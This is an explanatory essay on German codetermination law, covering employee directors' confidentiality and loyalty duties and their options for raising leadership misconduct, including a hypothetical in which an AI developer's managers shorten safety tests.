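# Can employee directors raise the alarm? Board secrecy and loyalty duties under codetermination and at AI developers

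## Employee seats on company boards and the duties that come with them

Codetermination is a legal system that gives employees seats on company boards and, separately, rights in the workplace through works councils. Many European countries have some form of it, and the German form is among the most far-reaching. In large German companies, the workforce chooses up to half of the supervisory board, which appoints, monitors and can dismiss the company's top managers. The members it chooses, called employee directors, have the same vote as the shareholders' directors, see the same papers, and owe the company the same duties of loyalty and confidentiality.

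An employee director's duty of confidentiality is easy to justify when the board is discussing a new factory, but harder to justify when the secret is wrongdoing by the company's managers. The director then has information that the workforce would want and a public authority might need, while the managers have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

### The two boards and the number of employee seats

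A German stock corporation has a management board, which runs the company from day to day, and a supervisory board, which sets the managers' pay and must approve certain major decisions. Nobody may sit on both. *The Governance System of Germany* (Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger, 2026) contrasts this with the single board used in the United States, Britain and Sweden. The German design has an obvious attraction for someone with an accusation against a manager, because the managers do not sit on the board responsible for dealing with it.

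The number of employee seats depends mainly on the size of the company's workforce. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2026), in *Grundzüge der Unternehmensmitbestimmung in Deutschland*, a survey by the German parliament's research service, describe three main regimes:

| Company | Employee side's share of the supervisory board | Who prevails if the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
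| More than 500 employees | One third | The shareholders' directors, by simple majority |
| More than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, through a casting vote |
| Coal, iron and steel, more than 1,000 employees | Equal numbers, plus one neutral member | The neutral member |

Only employees in Germany count towards these numbers, according to *Codetermination in Germany* (Fulton, 2020), a guide for foreign readers. Fulton reports that employees held half the seats at 641 companies in 2016, that 1,477 companies were in the size band for one-third representation in 2009, and that probably about 30 fall under the coal and steel rule. The two general regimes exempt publishers of news and opinion and companies with mainly political, religious, charitable, educational, scientific or artistic aims.

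The coal and steel rule is the oldest of the three. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951), published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, sets the standard board at eleven members. Each side has four representatives and one further member who comes from neither a union nor an employers' association and has no job or significant economic interest in the company. The eleventh member needs support from both sides.

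Elsewhere, employee directors hold half the seats but less than half the power. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), published by Gesetze im Internet, the federal government's online collection of statutes, governs companies with more than 2,000 employees. Electing a chair takes two thirds of the board. If no candidate reaches that, the shareholders' directors choose the chair and the employee directors choose the vice-chair. When a vote ties twice, the chair, but not the vice-chair, has a second vote.

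The employee directors cannot win a vote alone, but they may need only one ally. On a board of twenty, ten employee directors and one shareholders' director make a majority of eleven, so the casting vote is not needed. Dismissing a manager takes longer. It requires serious cause and, in the first round, the votes of two thirds of the members. If that vote fails, a four-person committee has a month to make a proposal, after which a simple majority of the members is enough. For an employee director with evidence against a chief executive, persuading one or two shareholders' directors is therefore a realistic aim inside the boardroom.

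### Who fills the seats, and who can take them away

The 1976 Act reserves some of the employee seats on a large company's board for union representatives and one for an executive employee, a senior member of staff who is not on the management board. The rest go to ordinary employees.

| Employees in the company | Board size | Ordinary employees | Executive employee | Union representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
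| 2,001 to 10,000 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| More than 20,000 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Unions with members in the company nominate their candidates, who are typically full-time officials. The executive staff nominate theirs in a separate secret vote. The whole workforce then votes on all three groups of candidates, directly in companies with up to 8,000 employees and through elected delegates in larger ones, unless the employees choose the other method. An employee candidate must be at least 18 and have worked for the company for a year.

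Smaller companies have a simpler procedure. Under the *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004), published by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, the workforce elects its directors by direct secret ballot from lists that works councils and employees put forward. If employees have only one or two seats, those seats must go to people who work at the company. In coal and steel companies, the works councils choose the candidates, some of them from union proposals, and the shareholders' meeting must accept them.

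The law deliberately makes it hard to remove an employee director before the end of the term, which is typically four years. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, three quarters of the ordinary employees with a vote must first petition to remove one of their directors. The delegates or the employees must then approve the removal by three quarters of the votes cast. For a union representative, the petition must come from the union that nominated them. Petitioning is easier under the 2004 Act, where a works council or a fifth of the voters can do it, but removal requires the same three-quarters vote.

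These rules protect a director from a passing mood in the workforce. They also depend on voters knowing what their director has been doing, and much of that is confidential. Leuchters and Gieseke (2023) write in *Verschwiegenheit*, the union-linked Hans Böckler Foundation's guide for new board members, that employees need information about their representatives' work because they can recall them.

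The managers cannot vote an employee director off the board, but they are the director's employer. Both general statutes forbid the company to obstruct employee directors or to disadvantage them because of their office, including in their careers. However, a director who holds a seat reserved for employees loses it when they are no longer eligible, so a lawful dismissal from the job also ends the board seat. A union official on the same board does not face this risk because the union pays their salary.

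### The works council is a different body

The supervisory board and the works council have little in common legally, though foreign readers often understandably confuse them because the same people tend to sit on both. Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), published by Gesetze im Internet, employees elect a works council to represent them in establishments that normally have at least five permanent employees with a vote. The council deals with social, personnel and economic matters and with the daily running of the workplace, and the employer cannot act on some questions without its agreement.

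Shortly before the Codetermination Act, Hensche (1975) contrasted the works council with the supervisory board. The works council consists only of employee representatives and faces the employer as an opposing party. It belongs to labour law, whereas the supervisory board belongs mostly to company law. Hensche wondered whether policy should treat the two as a unit, but Parliament kept them separate.

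Fulton reports that the employee directors who work for the company are normally the chairs or vice-chairs of its works council. Such a person may negotiate against the managers one day and supervise them on the company's behalf the next. If the board papers reveal that the managers have been lying about a site closure, the director has learned something very useful for the works council's negotiations, but has learned it as a board member. Leuchters and Gieseke locate the main conflicts of duty here, and advise these directors always to be clear about which of the two roles they are acting in. This is sound advice about conduct, but a director who follows it will still know what was in the papers when negotiating.

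### Care, loyalty and confidentiality

The directors' duties come from two sections of the Stock Corporation Act, the main German statute on companies with shares. Section 93 sets out the duties that management board members owe the company. Section 116 applies nearly all of Section 93 to the supervisory board and adds a sentence on secrecy.

The duty of care requires members to act as a prudent and conscientious manager would. A member does not breach it by making a business decision that turns out badly, provided the member acted on adequate information and reasonably believed the decision was in the company's interest. Supervisory board members oversee the managers, so for them care means reading the managers' reports, questioning the managers and following up signs of trouble. An employee director who finds evidence of fraud and does not tell the board may well be in breach.

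The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interest before personal or group interests. Leuchters and Gieseke derive this duty from the office, reasoning that anyone who sits on the supervisory board owes the company loyalty because the board is an organ of the company. They derive confidentiality from the same duty.

The duty of confidentiality forbids directors to pass company secrets and confidential board matters to outsiders, in principle anyone who sits on neither board. Section 93 covers confidential information and secrets that members learn through their office, especially trade and business secrets, and section 116 adds confidential reports and deliberations. An objective test determines what is secret, so the duty does not cover everything that happens in a meeting. The duty continues after a director leaves the board. A breach can lead to damages, removal and,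 in some cases, prosecution.

The duty of care requires a director who learns of misconduct to raise it, but the duty of confidentiality limits whom the director may tell.

All of this binds employee directors and shareholders' directors alike. The 1976 Act contains no separate code of conduct for employee directors; section 25 refers to general company law for the rights and obligations of the whole board. Under the 1951 Act, which has the plainest wording, all members have "the same rights and obligations" and take no orders or instructions. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages confirm that the freedom from instructions, the duty of secrecy and the standard of liability are the same for employee directors under the two general statutes. A union cannot order its official on the board to reveal a document, and neither a workforce nor a large investor can bind its director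 to do so.

### The company interest

German law requires every supervisory board member to be loyal to the company interest, which includes the interests of both shareholders and employees. A duty of loyalty to shareholders alone would suit an employee director poorly. According to the foreword of the *German Corporate Governance Code*, a set of principles and recommendations for listed companies, the management and supervisory boards must take account of shareholders, the workforce and other groups connected with the enterprise, with the aim of securing the company's continued existence and sustainable value creation.

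Leuchters and Gieseke conclude that because the employees' interest is one component of the company interest, it can outweigh the others in a particular case and can affect whether information has to stay secret. They write for a foundation close to the unions, so their emphasis on this point is unsurprising. Still, their argument follows from the definition, because a director who weighs employees' interests is applying the company-interest standard if those interests are part of it.

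The definition does not rank the interests it includes. Suppose the managers have concealed a safety defect at a plant. Disclosure would help the people who work there, but it might lose the company a contract on which their jobs depend. Both effects count under the company interest, and the director has to weigh them without a fixed rule for how much each matters. It is clearer that the company interest is distinct from the managers' interest, so a chief executive's wish to avoid embarrassment does not count merely because the chief executive runs the company.

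### Why secrecy came with the right to know

The supervisory board can monitor managers only if they keep it informed. The law therefore requires the management board to report on its business policy at least once a year and on the course of business at least once a quarter, and it allows the supervisory board to inspect the company's books. The arrangement also depends on secrecy. Managers will share their plans earlier and more candidly if they can expect them not to reach a competitor or a newspaper, and board members will argue more freely with each other.

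Employee seats on German boards have come with duties from the start. Köstler (2010), in *Verschwiegenheitspflicht*, another Hans Böckler Foundation guide, traces this link to the Works Councils Act of 1920, which gave works councils rights to information and, as a counterweight, a duty of confidentiality. That act and another in 1922 gave works council members seats on the supervisory board, where they were subject to the same rules as the other members. In 1930 the highest labour court considered the dismissal of a works council member who had reported back from the supervisory board. It held that how far board matters must be kept confidential from the works council or the workforce depends on the individual case.

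After the war, secrecy rules differed between supervisory boards. The *Works Constitution Act* (1952) gave employees a third of the seats on supervisory boards and, as Köstler recounts, tied their secrecy to the rule for works councils, while the coal and steel boards followed the company law of 1937. Sections 93 and 116 of the Stock Corporation Act of 1965 replaced these separate rules and have since governed secrecy on every supervisory board that the law makes compulsory, whichever side a member comes from.

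The latest change came in 2002, when parliament added the sentence in section 116 on confidential reports and deliberations. The year before, a government commission had recommended that supervisory boards receive better information, and argued that a corresponding duty of secrecy had to go with it and that the law should counter leaks more effectively. Köstler considers the added sentence superfluous. The official explanation of the bill kept the objective test for what is secret, and a sentence about "confidential" reports presupposes that other reports are not confidential, so readers still have to work out which are which. This is persuasive on the wording, though parliament did signal with the amendment that it took leaks seriously.

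Under these rules, the board keeps information secret, and managers are expected to report to it honestly in return. Managers who deceive the board still benefit from its secrecy, and neither section 93 nor section 116 contains an express exception for that situation.

### Three kinds of leadership misconduct

How far a director may go in raising the alarm depends a good deal on what the leaders have done. Leadership misconduct, meaning wrongdoing by top managers, covers three different things.

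Breaches of law are the most familiar reason to raise the alarm. The standard German example is the accounting fraud at the payments company Wirecard. Redenius-Hövermann and Strenger note that a 2021 statute, passed after the fraud, made audit committees compulsory and required financial expertise on them. When a law is broken, an authority exists to investigate, and the legislature has already decided that the conduct is unacceptable.

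A breach of duty to the company or the board may not be an offence. Suppose large acquisitions require the supervisory board's consent, and the chief executive signs one without asking. The company and its board are the injured parties, and the board has the power to act. A regulator might have no reason to take an interest. Some breaches may also be offences, since a manager who hides a loss from the board may also be falsifying the accounts.

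Lawful but dangerous uses of power are the hardest case. The managers of an AI developer might, for example, cut short the safety tests on a powerful new model to release it before a rival's, in a country where no statute prescribes the tests. They would have broken no law and, if the board had set no conditions, perhaps no duty to the board. The danger would fall largely on people outside the company. The question of whether employee directors can raise the alarm arises for AI developers in particular because their staff may be the first to see such a decision coming, and a board seat for staff is a weak safeguard if its holder must keep quiet about it.

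## Deciding whether the information is secret

An employee director who finds signs of wrongdoing in the board papers must first decide whether the duty of confidentiality covers that information. Each board member has to make this judgment personally, but the standard is objective, so a director who honestly gets it wrong may still have breached the duty.

### What makes a fact secret

A fact is a company secret if few people know it and the company has an objective interest in keeping it that way. *Privatisierungsvarianten der Deutschen Bahn AG "mit und ohne Netz"* (2006), a legal opinion by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages for a member of parliament, adds that the company must want secrecy, although a presumed wish is enough.

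"Few people" means a closed circle. Information is no longer secret once a newspaper has reported it as fact or the company has announced it to the stock market. Opinions can be secret too, such as a manager's view of the company's finances. Köstler notes that the managers can release a fact from secrecy, either openly at a press conference or tacitly, by letting people in the company get used to discussing such things. The supervisory board decides whether and when to disclose matters that belong to it alone, such as its dismissal of a manager.

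It is less clear how much harm disclosure must threaten for information to count as secret. Köstler asks whether disclosure would do the company significant damage, and he is wary of counting a loss of reputation or of business partners' trust. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste ask what a sensible and well-informed management would keep confidential to protect the company's advantage and standing. The difference matters because exposing misconduct nearly always hurts a company's reputation. If reputation counts fully, almost any scandal could qualify as a secret.

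Legal writers disagree about what the statute's other category, "confidential information", covers. Some say it covers facts that people already know but that the company has good reason not to discuss openly, and others say it covers personal matters and events inside the two boards. Köstler argues that here too the test must be whether secrecy is objectively needed. The category affects the penalty, because section 404 of the Stock Corporation Act makes it a crime to disclose company secrets without authority, while leaking merely confidential information has only civil consequences.

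A press report may not free a director to confirm the story. In 2006 the higher regional court in Stuttgart reasoned that passing on information can harm a company even when the information is no longer secret. Köstler thinks this reasoning is wrong because it seems to return control to the managers. But he agrees with the court that board members may not simply decide for themselves what is confidential. They must apply the test carefully, and a court can check the result.

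The duty of secrecy covers only what a member learns through the office, but this limit is loose. Leuchters and Gieseke consider a connection with the board seat enough, even if the member did nothing to obtain the information. An employee director who works in the accounts department and sees a suspicious invoice there has learned of it as an employee, so the duties of that job apply rather than those of a board member. Those duties may also require silence. The distinction becomes hard to maintain once the same invoice appears in the board papers.

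### The Bayer ruling

The leading case is a 1975 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH) concerning the chemicals company Bayer. The dispute was over how far the supervisory board's rules of procedure could determine what members had to keep secret. The court held that neither a company's articles nor its board's rules of procedure can loosen or tighten the statutory duty.

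Under the objective test, the statute makes secrecy depend on the company's actual interest, so a majority of the board can express an opinion about that interest but cannot settle it by a vote. Köstler also argues that, because the duty of secrecy restricts freedom of expression, the constitution requires the restriction to come from a statute. He is therefore suspicious even of softer rules, such as guidelines that describe the members' freedom too narrowly or a requirement to consult the chair when in doubt. If a majority could decide what is secret, the shareholders' directors could silence the employee side on any subject.

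The rule also works against employee directors, because a German company that wanted them to speak more freely could not write a general exemption into its articles. However, its managers could still release particular facts.

The judges called the management board the master of the company's secrets and treated its request for confidentiality as an important indication that information is secret. A supervisory board member may not disregard such a request without careful examination and, where necessary, expert advice. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the managers have this role because they set the company's policy and so help to define its interest. They must still classify information by objective criteria, and may be liable for damages if they get it wrong.

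The opinion arose from a dispute over a consultants' report on privatising the national railway, Deutsche Bahn. A parliamentary committee had received the report with about 100 pages wholly or partly blacked out to protect the company's secrets, though some of the withheld material could have been pieced together from public sources with considerable effort. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste concluded that the railway could not invoke the duty of secrecy against parliament, because its planned flotation needed parliament's consent and informing members was in the railway's own interest. The company's secrecy label thus failed the objective test, but this case is easier than a lone director's because parliament had its own secrecy rules and the managers would have made the disclosure.

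### Votes and remarks in the meeting

The Bayer judges held that other board members' votes, their positions and any personal remarks clearly meant only for those present are generally confidential by their nature and fall under the duty of secrecy "to the widest extent". They reasoned that if a member could take everything straight to the public, the others would stop speaking freely and the company would suffer.

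The same court later put less weight on this reason. Köstler quotes a 1997 judgment about shareholders' access to the minutes of a private limited company's supervisory board. The judges said it was a mistake to think that the duty exists to make unhindered discussion possible. They treated candour as a side effect that parliament had not directly aimed at. But in BGH (2013) the judges allowed managers, as a rule, to refuse shareholders' questions about confidential events in supervisory board meetings. The 1997 judgment helps someone arguing about the duty's purpose, but a director would be unwise to treat it as permission to repeat a colleague's words outside the board.

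### Disclosure in the company's interest

Under the Bayer ruling, the company's interest may also require members to discuss a board matter outside the board, in a closed circle or even in public, to clear up misunderstandings, prevent unrest or otherwise improve the company's internal and external relations. The judges refused to set rigid rules for this, so it depends on the individual case. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste conclude that the duty of silence ends where the company's interest requires someone to speak.

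An employee director might argue from this that a company gains when its managers' wrongdoing comes to light, because the wrongdoing then stops. The argument is sound, but it does not show that this director must be the one to speak, or that a newspaper is the right audience. If the supervisory board can stop the conduct quietly, outside disclosure may do the company more harm without any added benefit. The argument is stronger when the board knows about the conduct and does nothing.

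The drafters of the 2002 reform were much less accommodating. In their official explanation, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, they wrote that public relations are not part of a supervisory board member's job. They added that members may not influence a pending decision by publishing information early to create public pressure, damage individuals or present the company with a fait accompli. Köstler rejects the first claim and maintains that employee directors may speak publicly, even jointly, about matters that are not secret. His argument is stronger on non-secret matters, because the statute forbids disclosing certain information but does not ban speaking in general. The drafters' warning is harder to dismiss on secret matters, because a director who leaks to block a decision is doing exactly what they warned against.

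### The presumption of 2002

The same explanation adds a presumption to the objective test. If the source of the information, whether the management board or the supervisory board itself, expressly marks it as confidential, an objective interest in secrecy is presumed. If either board classes information as not confidential, that classification is also presumed to be right.

A director who sees an important indication has to think carefully, but one who faces a presumption has to find reasons strong enough to overcome it. A justice ministry official said the passage clearly stated what the Bayer court had already held. Köstler disagrees, and the wording he quotes from the judgment supports him because it refers to an indication that calls for examination.

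Köstler also points out that the presumption appears only in the explanation, which does not have the force of law. The German trade union confederation had objected to an earlier version, and the drafters reworded the passage. The statutory sentence changed too. The justice ministry's draft, *Entwurf Reform des Aktien- und Bilanzrechts*, would have bound members to "special" secrecy about confidential reports and deliberations. The final text binds them "in particular" to secrecy about them, which makes it harder to argue that parliament created a second, stricter duty.

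The two readings differ less in practice than they seem to. Both let a director show that the mark is wrong, and even Leuchters and Gieseke tell directors to examine marked documents with extra care. If managers are hiding their own misconduct, the mark should carry little weight on either reading. Directors defer to managers because managers know the company's interest, but in this case the managers have a strong motive to misstate it.

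### Can evidence of wrongdoing be a secret?

German lawyers have argued for decades about whether the law protects secrets that are evidence of lawbreaking. Most of the argument concerned section 17 of the Unfair Competition Act, which until 2019 made it a crime for employees to betray trade secrets. Brockhaus (2020), in *Das Geschäftsgeheimnisgesetz*, reports that most writers probably thought the section covered such secrets. He takes the opposite view, and labour court decisions reported in 1931 and 1970 gave that view some support.

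The majority first argues from the definition of a secret that evidence of an offence can qualify as one. Courts required a legitimate interest in secrecy, and the Federal Court of Justice found one where disclosure could cause the holder economic harm. Evidence of a price-fixing cartel easily meets that test, since exposure could lead to fines and lost customers. The majority also argues that hiding an offence is a different act from committing it, so wanting to keep it secret does not automatically conflict with the law. For example, a lawyer must keep a client's past crimes confidential.

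Brockhaus concedes that the word "legitimate" alone cannot settle the question. He mainly argues that the legal system would contradict itself if it banned tax evasion, corruption and illegal arms dealing but punished employees who revealed them. The state can stop offences only if its authorities hear about them. He compares this to patent law, which grants no patent for an invention whose commercial use would offend public order. The law protects what clients tell lawyers and patients tell doctors because people need to confide in them, but an employer's relationship with its staff gives no comparable reason for secrecy.

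The contradiction argument is convincing for reports to the authorities, but less so for other audiences. A tax office needs to know about tax evasion, while a competitor does not. If evidence of an offence is never a secret, the law of secrets does not protect the company, whoever receives the evidence. If it is a secret with an exception for justified disclosures, the audience and the amount disclosed both matter. The second approach suits a board member better, because the papers that prove an offence often contain customer names, prices and other material that the company may properly protect.

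The argument works best for breaches of law and is much weaker when a chief executive has merely bypassed the board. If the managers of an AI developer lawfully shorten the safety tests on a new model, the legal system does not contradict itself by protecting the plan's secrecy. A director who wants to reveal the plan has to argue that disclosure is in the company's interest, which may include avoiding a serious accident. The managers will probably reply that an early release is in the company's interest too.

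### What the Trade Secrets Act changed

The Trade Secrets Act, which came into force on 26 April 2019, put into German law an EU directive on the protection of confidential business information. It replaced section 17 and, for the first time in this dispute, gave lawyers a statutory definition to argue over. In the text that the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, the federal justice ministry, publishes, a trade secret must meet three conditions:

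- People who normally deal with this kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, and it has economic value for that reason.
- Its lawful holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.
- There is a legitimate interest in keeping it secret.

Brockhaus reads the third condition, a legitimate interest in secrecy, as excluding evidence of unlawful conduct. Critics object that the directive contains no such general requirement and deals with conflicts of interest through its exceptions. They argue that parliament therefore narrowed the definition more than EU law allowed. The Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) nevertheless cited the condition in March 2020 when it described what counts as a trade secret. Courts therefore use this requirement, but lawyers can still disagree about whether an interest in hiding an offence is legitimate.

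The second change, section 5 of the Act, is easier to use. It permits someone to disclose a trade secret to expose an unlawful act or professional or other misconduct, provided the disclosure is suitable for protecting the general public interest. The misconduct need not be illegal. Brockhaus argues that employees who meet these conditions may go to an outside body without first trying to fix the problem internally, and that only disclosure to the public may sometimes require more.

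An employee director cannot safely assume that section 5 of the Trade Secrets Act applies to a board member's duty of secrecy. The section lifts that Act's own prohibitions, but the director's duty comes from the Stock Corporation Act. That duty is also wider, since it covers confidential reports and deliberations that may have no economic value. The Trade Secrets Act expressly leaves untouched the rights and duties of the employment relationship and the rights of employee representative bodies. A seat on the supervisory board is not an employment relationship, so this clause does not settle the question, but it suggests that parliament did not intend the Act to change every related duty of secrecy.

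Brockhaus argues that courts should consider the Act's definition when they interpret other criminal provisions, and section 404 of the Stock Corporation Act is an obvious candidate. If a court followed him, a director who revealed evidence of a crime might escape punishment because the evidence was never a protected secret. The civil duty would still apply, and the director could still be removed from the board. A director who needs firmer protection has to seek it under the separate whistleblower statute.

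### Four items from one meeting

A director might leave a meeting with four pieces of information: the chief executive has filed false expense claims, the company is planning a merger, a colleague made an unguarded remark, and the director voted against extending the chief executive's contract.

The expense claims are the hardest of the four. Few people know about them, but the company is the victim and has an interest in getting its money back. The chief executive's embarrassment does not count as a reason for secrecy, though there may be good reasons for keeping the matter secret temporarily, for instance so that the chief executive cannot destroy receipts before an investigator sees them. Evidence of the fraud itself would not be a trade secret on Brockhaus's approach, but could be on the majority's. The board's discussion of how to respond is confidential on either view. A director should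 therefore treat the matter as secret towards outsiders until a lawyer has advised otherwise, but can still raise it with the rest of the supervisory board.

The merger plan is clearly a secret, because few people know of it and a leak could raise the price or end the negotiations. If the company is listed, the law on inside information will probably restrict disclosure as well. Employees have an interest in knowing whether their jobs are at risk, and that interest counts as part of the company interest. But during the negotiations it will rarely outweigh the damage a leak would do to everyone with a stake in the company, including the workforce. The plan stops being secret when the company announces it, but what the members said about it remains secret.

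Suppose the colleague said that the board would be better off not asking about the expense claims. This is the sort of personal statement the Bayer court had in mind, and a director should not repeat it outside the board, however revealing it is. The court wrote that such remarks are "generally" confidential, so a remark that was itself part of an offence might be an exception. In most cases the director does not need the remark, because the receipts are better evidence and using them does not expose what a colleague said in the meeting.

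Directors have the most freedom to disclose their own votes. Köstler observes that the Bayer court protected the votes of *other* members, and infers that members may reveal their own unless the subject of the vote is itself secret. Several employee directors may do so together. According to the more cautious 2002 explanation, voting behaviour can remain confidential even after the subject has become public. Joint disclosure can also reveal other members' votes. If it is known that the chair's casting vote broke a six-to-six tie on a board of twelve, and all six employee directors announce that they voted no, everyone can work out how each shareholders' director voted. A single director who discloses one vote avoids that problem. Once the company has announced the new contract, the director can probably say "I voted against it", and colleagues and journalists may draw their own conclusions.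 Giving the false expense claims as the reason would also disclose those claims, which are the hardest item on the list.

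## Raising the matter inside the board

An employee director who has seen the chief executive's false expense claims may show the receipts to any other member of the supervisory board, because members have no duty of secrecy toward each other. Leuchters and Gieseke apply this even to matters that only a committee has handled. The employee directors can therefore discuss the claims at their own meeting before the full board meets, as long as nobody from outside the board is present.

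Supervisory board members can normally also speak freely to the managers about the running of the company, because the management board controls the company's secrets. But Leuchters and Gieseke add that the duty of confidentiality may require members to keep information from the management board when the supervisory board wants to discuss a manager's possible misconduct. A chief executive who hears of the suspicion early could destroy receipts or agree on a story with colleagues. Some of the board's ordinary tools involve the managers and would warn them, so the order of steps matters.

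### What one member can do alone

The supervisory board gets most of its information from the managers' own reports, as FAU's lecture slides *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026) point out. Köstler's guide for employee directors on boards with one-third employee representation, *Rechtsleitfaden für Aufsichtsratsmitglieder nach dem Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz 2004* (2010), quotes the legal scholar Lutter, who compared this to making a prisoner supply the ropes for tying him up.

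Section 90 of the Stock Corporation Act lets any supervisory board member demand a report from the managers at any time. According to *Rechte und Pflichten*, a guide from the Hans Böckler Foundation, the member can ask about almost anything in the company's affairs, and can ask for more if the answer is insufficient. The managers could once refuse a request from one member unless a second backed it. The justice ministry's draft of the 2002 reform removed that condition, and the current Act does not contain it.

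The power matters even more in private limited companies. FAU notes that their managers have to report to the supervisory board only when it asks, whereas a stock corporation's managers must also report at regular intervals.

The managers send the report to the whole board, so a member cannot get a private answer. The request also shows the managers what the member is interested in, though a broad request for all senior managers' expenses over three years reveals less than a request for the bill from one dinner. The Act requires the answer to be conscientious and faithful, and as a rule in text form. A chief executive who lies in it therefore commits a second breach, and the document can be used to prove it.

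Under Section 110, any member may require the chair to call a board meeting by stating the purpose and the reasons. The chair must then send the invitations without undue delay, and the meeting must take place within two weeks of the invitation. If the chair refuses, the member may call the meeting, setting out the facts and an agenda. Members can also use the section to put an item on the agenda, according to the Bundestag's research service in a 2016 paper on who controls a chief executive.

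If a suspicion must stay hidden from the managers, raising it at a meeting is usually the better first step. Managers often attend supervisory board meetings, but the Act gives them no express right to attend, and the board can discuss the suspicion without them. If the board calls in the company's auditor as an expert, the managers do not attend unless the board considers their presence necessary.

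### What takes a majority

A single member can ask questions and have a board meeting called, but any stronger step requires a decision of the board. The table assumes a company under the 1976 Act with a board of twenty members, all of whom vote.

| Step | Provision | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a report | Section 90, Stock Corporation Act | None |
| Demand or call a board meeting | Section 110 | None |
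| Inspect records or hire experts | Section 111 | 11 |
| Make a type of transaction subject to the board's consent | Section 111 | 11 |
| Call a shareholders' meeting | Section 111 | 11 |
| Claim damages from a manager | Sections 93 and 112 | 11 |
| Dismiss a manager | Section 84, and section 31 of the Codetermination Act | 14 in the first round, 11 in the second |

Inspection is the most useful of these powers against suspected fraud, because it does not depend on the managers' honesty. The board may examine the company's books, cash and other assets, and it can send individual members or hire outside experts to do so. Volkswagen's supervisory board hired a law firm in October 2015 to investigate what caused the diesel affair and who was responsible, according to the BGH's *Urteil vom 30. September 2025, II ZR 154/23* (2025). Such an inquiry is less convincing when the supervisory board's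 own knowledge is in question. In 2017 a court in Celle also appointed a special auditor, whose task included finding out when each of the two boards had learned of the manipulated engine software.

Members of the audit committee can get information more quickly because they can request it, through the committee's chair, directly from the heads of certain departments, such as the one responsible for internal controls. However, the management board must be told without delay, so this route is unsuitable for a secret inquiry.

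The board can address some problems without investigators. In *Einheit 12*, an earlier set of lecture slides, Fest (2022) has the board first talk to the managers and then pass a resolution formally disapproving of what they did. This resolution has no immediate legal effect on a manager's position, but it rules out any later claim that the board had tacitly agreed.

The consent requirement matters most when the managers have broken no law. Köstler reports that textbooks often describe the board as supervising whether the managers' conduct is expedient and economical as well as lawful. So an employee director at an AI developer could properly object in the boardroom to a plan to cut short a new model's safety tests, and could ask the board to make the release subject to its consent. FAU confirms that the board can impose such a requirement on a single important transaction. The statute does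 not specify whether a model release counts as one, though there seems to be a good case that a flagship model's release does. If the board refuses consent, the managers can ask the shareholders' meeting to override the refusal, which requires three quarters of the votes cast.

### Counting to eleven

Suppose the board has ten employee directors and ten shareholders' directors, including the chair. The employee directors move to hire an outside law firm to examine the expense claims, and the vote splits ten to ten.

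The motion has failed. Under the Codetermination Act, as translated in worker-participation.eu's *Act on the Co-determination of Employees (MitbestG)* (2017), an ordinary resolution needs a majority of the votes cast, and ten out of twenty is not a majority. A chair who opposes the inquiry therefore does not need the casting vote. The casting vote matters when the shareholders' side wants to pass a motion of its own, such as one to accept the chief executive's explanation and close the matter. If the vote on that motion ties twice, the chair's extra vote carries it by eleven to ten. Köstler quotes the Federal Constitutional Court's 1979 judgment on the Act, which described the shareholders' side as having a slight preponderance.

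An abstention can give the employee directors a majority. If one shareholders' director would rather not vote against a colleague but cannot bring himself to vote for the chief executive, he can abstain. The motion then passes ten to nine and the board instructs the law firm. A cautious shareholders' director may find abstaining much easier than openly joining the employee side.

A boycott by the other directors would not stop the employee directors. The board can take decisions if at least half its full membership takes part, so the ten employee directors are enough on their own and would win by ten votes to nil. Members who cannot attend may take part by sending a written vote through a colleague. But if one employee director stays away without doing so, only nine members take part and the board cannot make a decision.

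The ten employee directors may not all vote together. One of them is the executive employee, whose career depends on the managers under suspicion. If that director sides with the chief executive, the motion loses by eleven to nine, and the other nine need two shareholders' directors to change their votes.

Dismissal is harder. Only the supervisory board can do it, and Frankfurt School's *OECD Factbook Corporate Governance in Germany* notes that even a company's articles cannot give that power to the shareholders' meeting. On this board, the two-thirds majority needed in the first round is fourteen votes, so the ten employee directors would need four from the other side. If the motion falls short, a committee of the chair, the vice-chair and one member from each side steps in. In the second round, eleven votes are enough. The Act bases these majorities on the whole membership rather than the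 votes cast, so ten votes in favour would fail even if everyone else abstained.

If the second round fails too, the chair has two votes in a third. This helps the employee directors only in the unusual case where the chair supports dismissal but one employee director does not, since the other nine plus the chair's two votes make eleven. If all ten had voted with the chair, they would already have had eleven votes in the second round.

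The board also needs serious cause to dismiss a manager, however many members vote for it. Under the Act, this includes gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company properly, and a vote of no confidence by the shareholders' meeting, unless the shareholders' reasons were plainly irrelevant. Deliberately false expense claims ought to qualify as a gross breach, but a lawful decision to shorten safety tests probably would not unless the managers had ignored a condition the board had set. A dismissal takes effect at once and stands until a court makes a final ruling that it is invalid, so a chief executive cannot stay in office by suing. Claims under the manager's employment contract are a separate matter.

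### When silence is a breach

A director who knows of the false claims and tells nobody on the board cannot use confidentiality as a defence, because that duty does not prevent directors from raising the matter with the board. The duty of care's protection for business decisions does not help much either, since keeping quiet about suspected fraud is hardly a business decision made on adequate information. American directors also have a duty to respond to warning signs, though US courts apply a different standard for liability.

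The Act does not specify how much evidence triggers the duty. A canteen rumour probably calls for a question or two. A member who finds a forged receipt should tell the board. If the chair promises to look into it and three months pass without an answer, a careful member asks again and then demands a meeting. Inaction is hard to excuse because any member can demand a report or a meeting alone. Where a step needs eleven votes, one member can be expected only to propose it, argue for it and vote for it.

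Even if a friendly board would never sue an employee director for failing to speak, someone else may acquire the company's claims and sue. The BGH's *Urteil vom 14. Oktober 2025, II ZR 78/24* (2025) concerns a creditor who had won judgments against a company but could collect only part of the money. He seized the company's alleged damages claims against a member of its supervisory board and sued that member personally for about €143,000, alleging a breach of the duty of care.

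### ARAG/Garmenbeck and the duty to pursue claims

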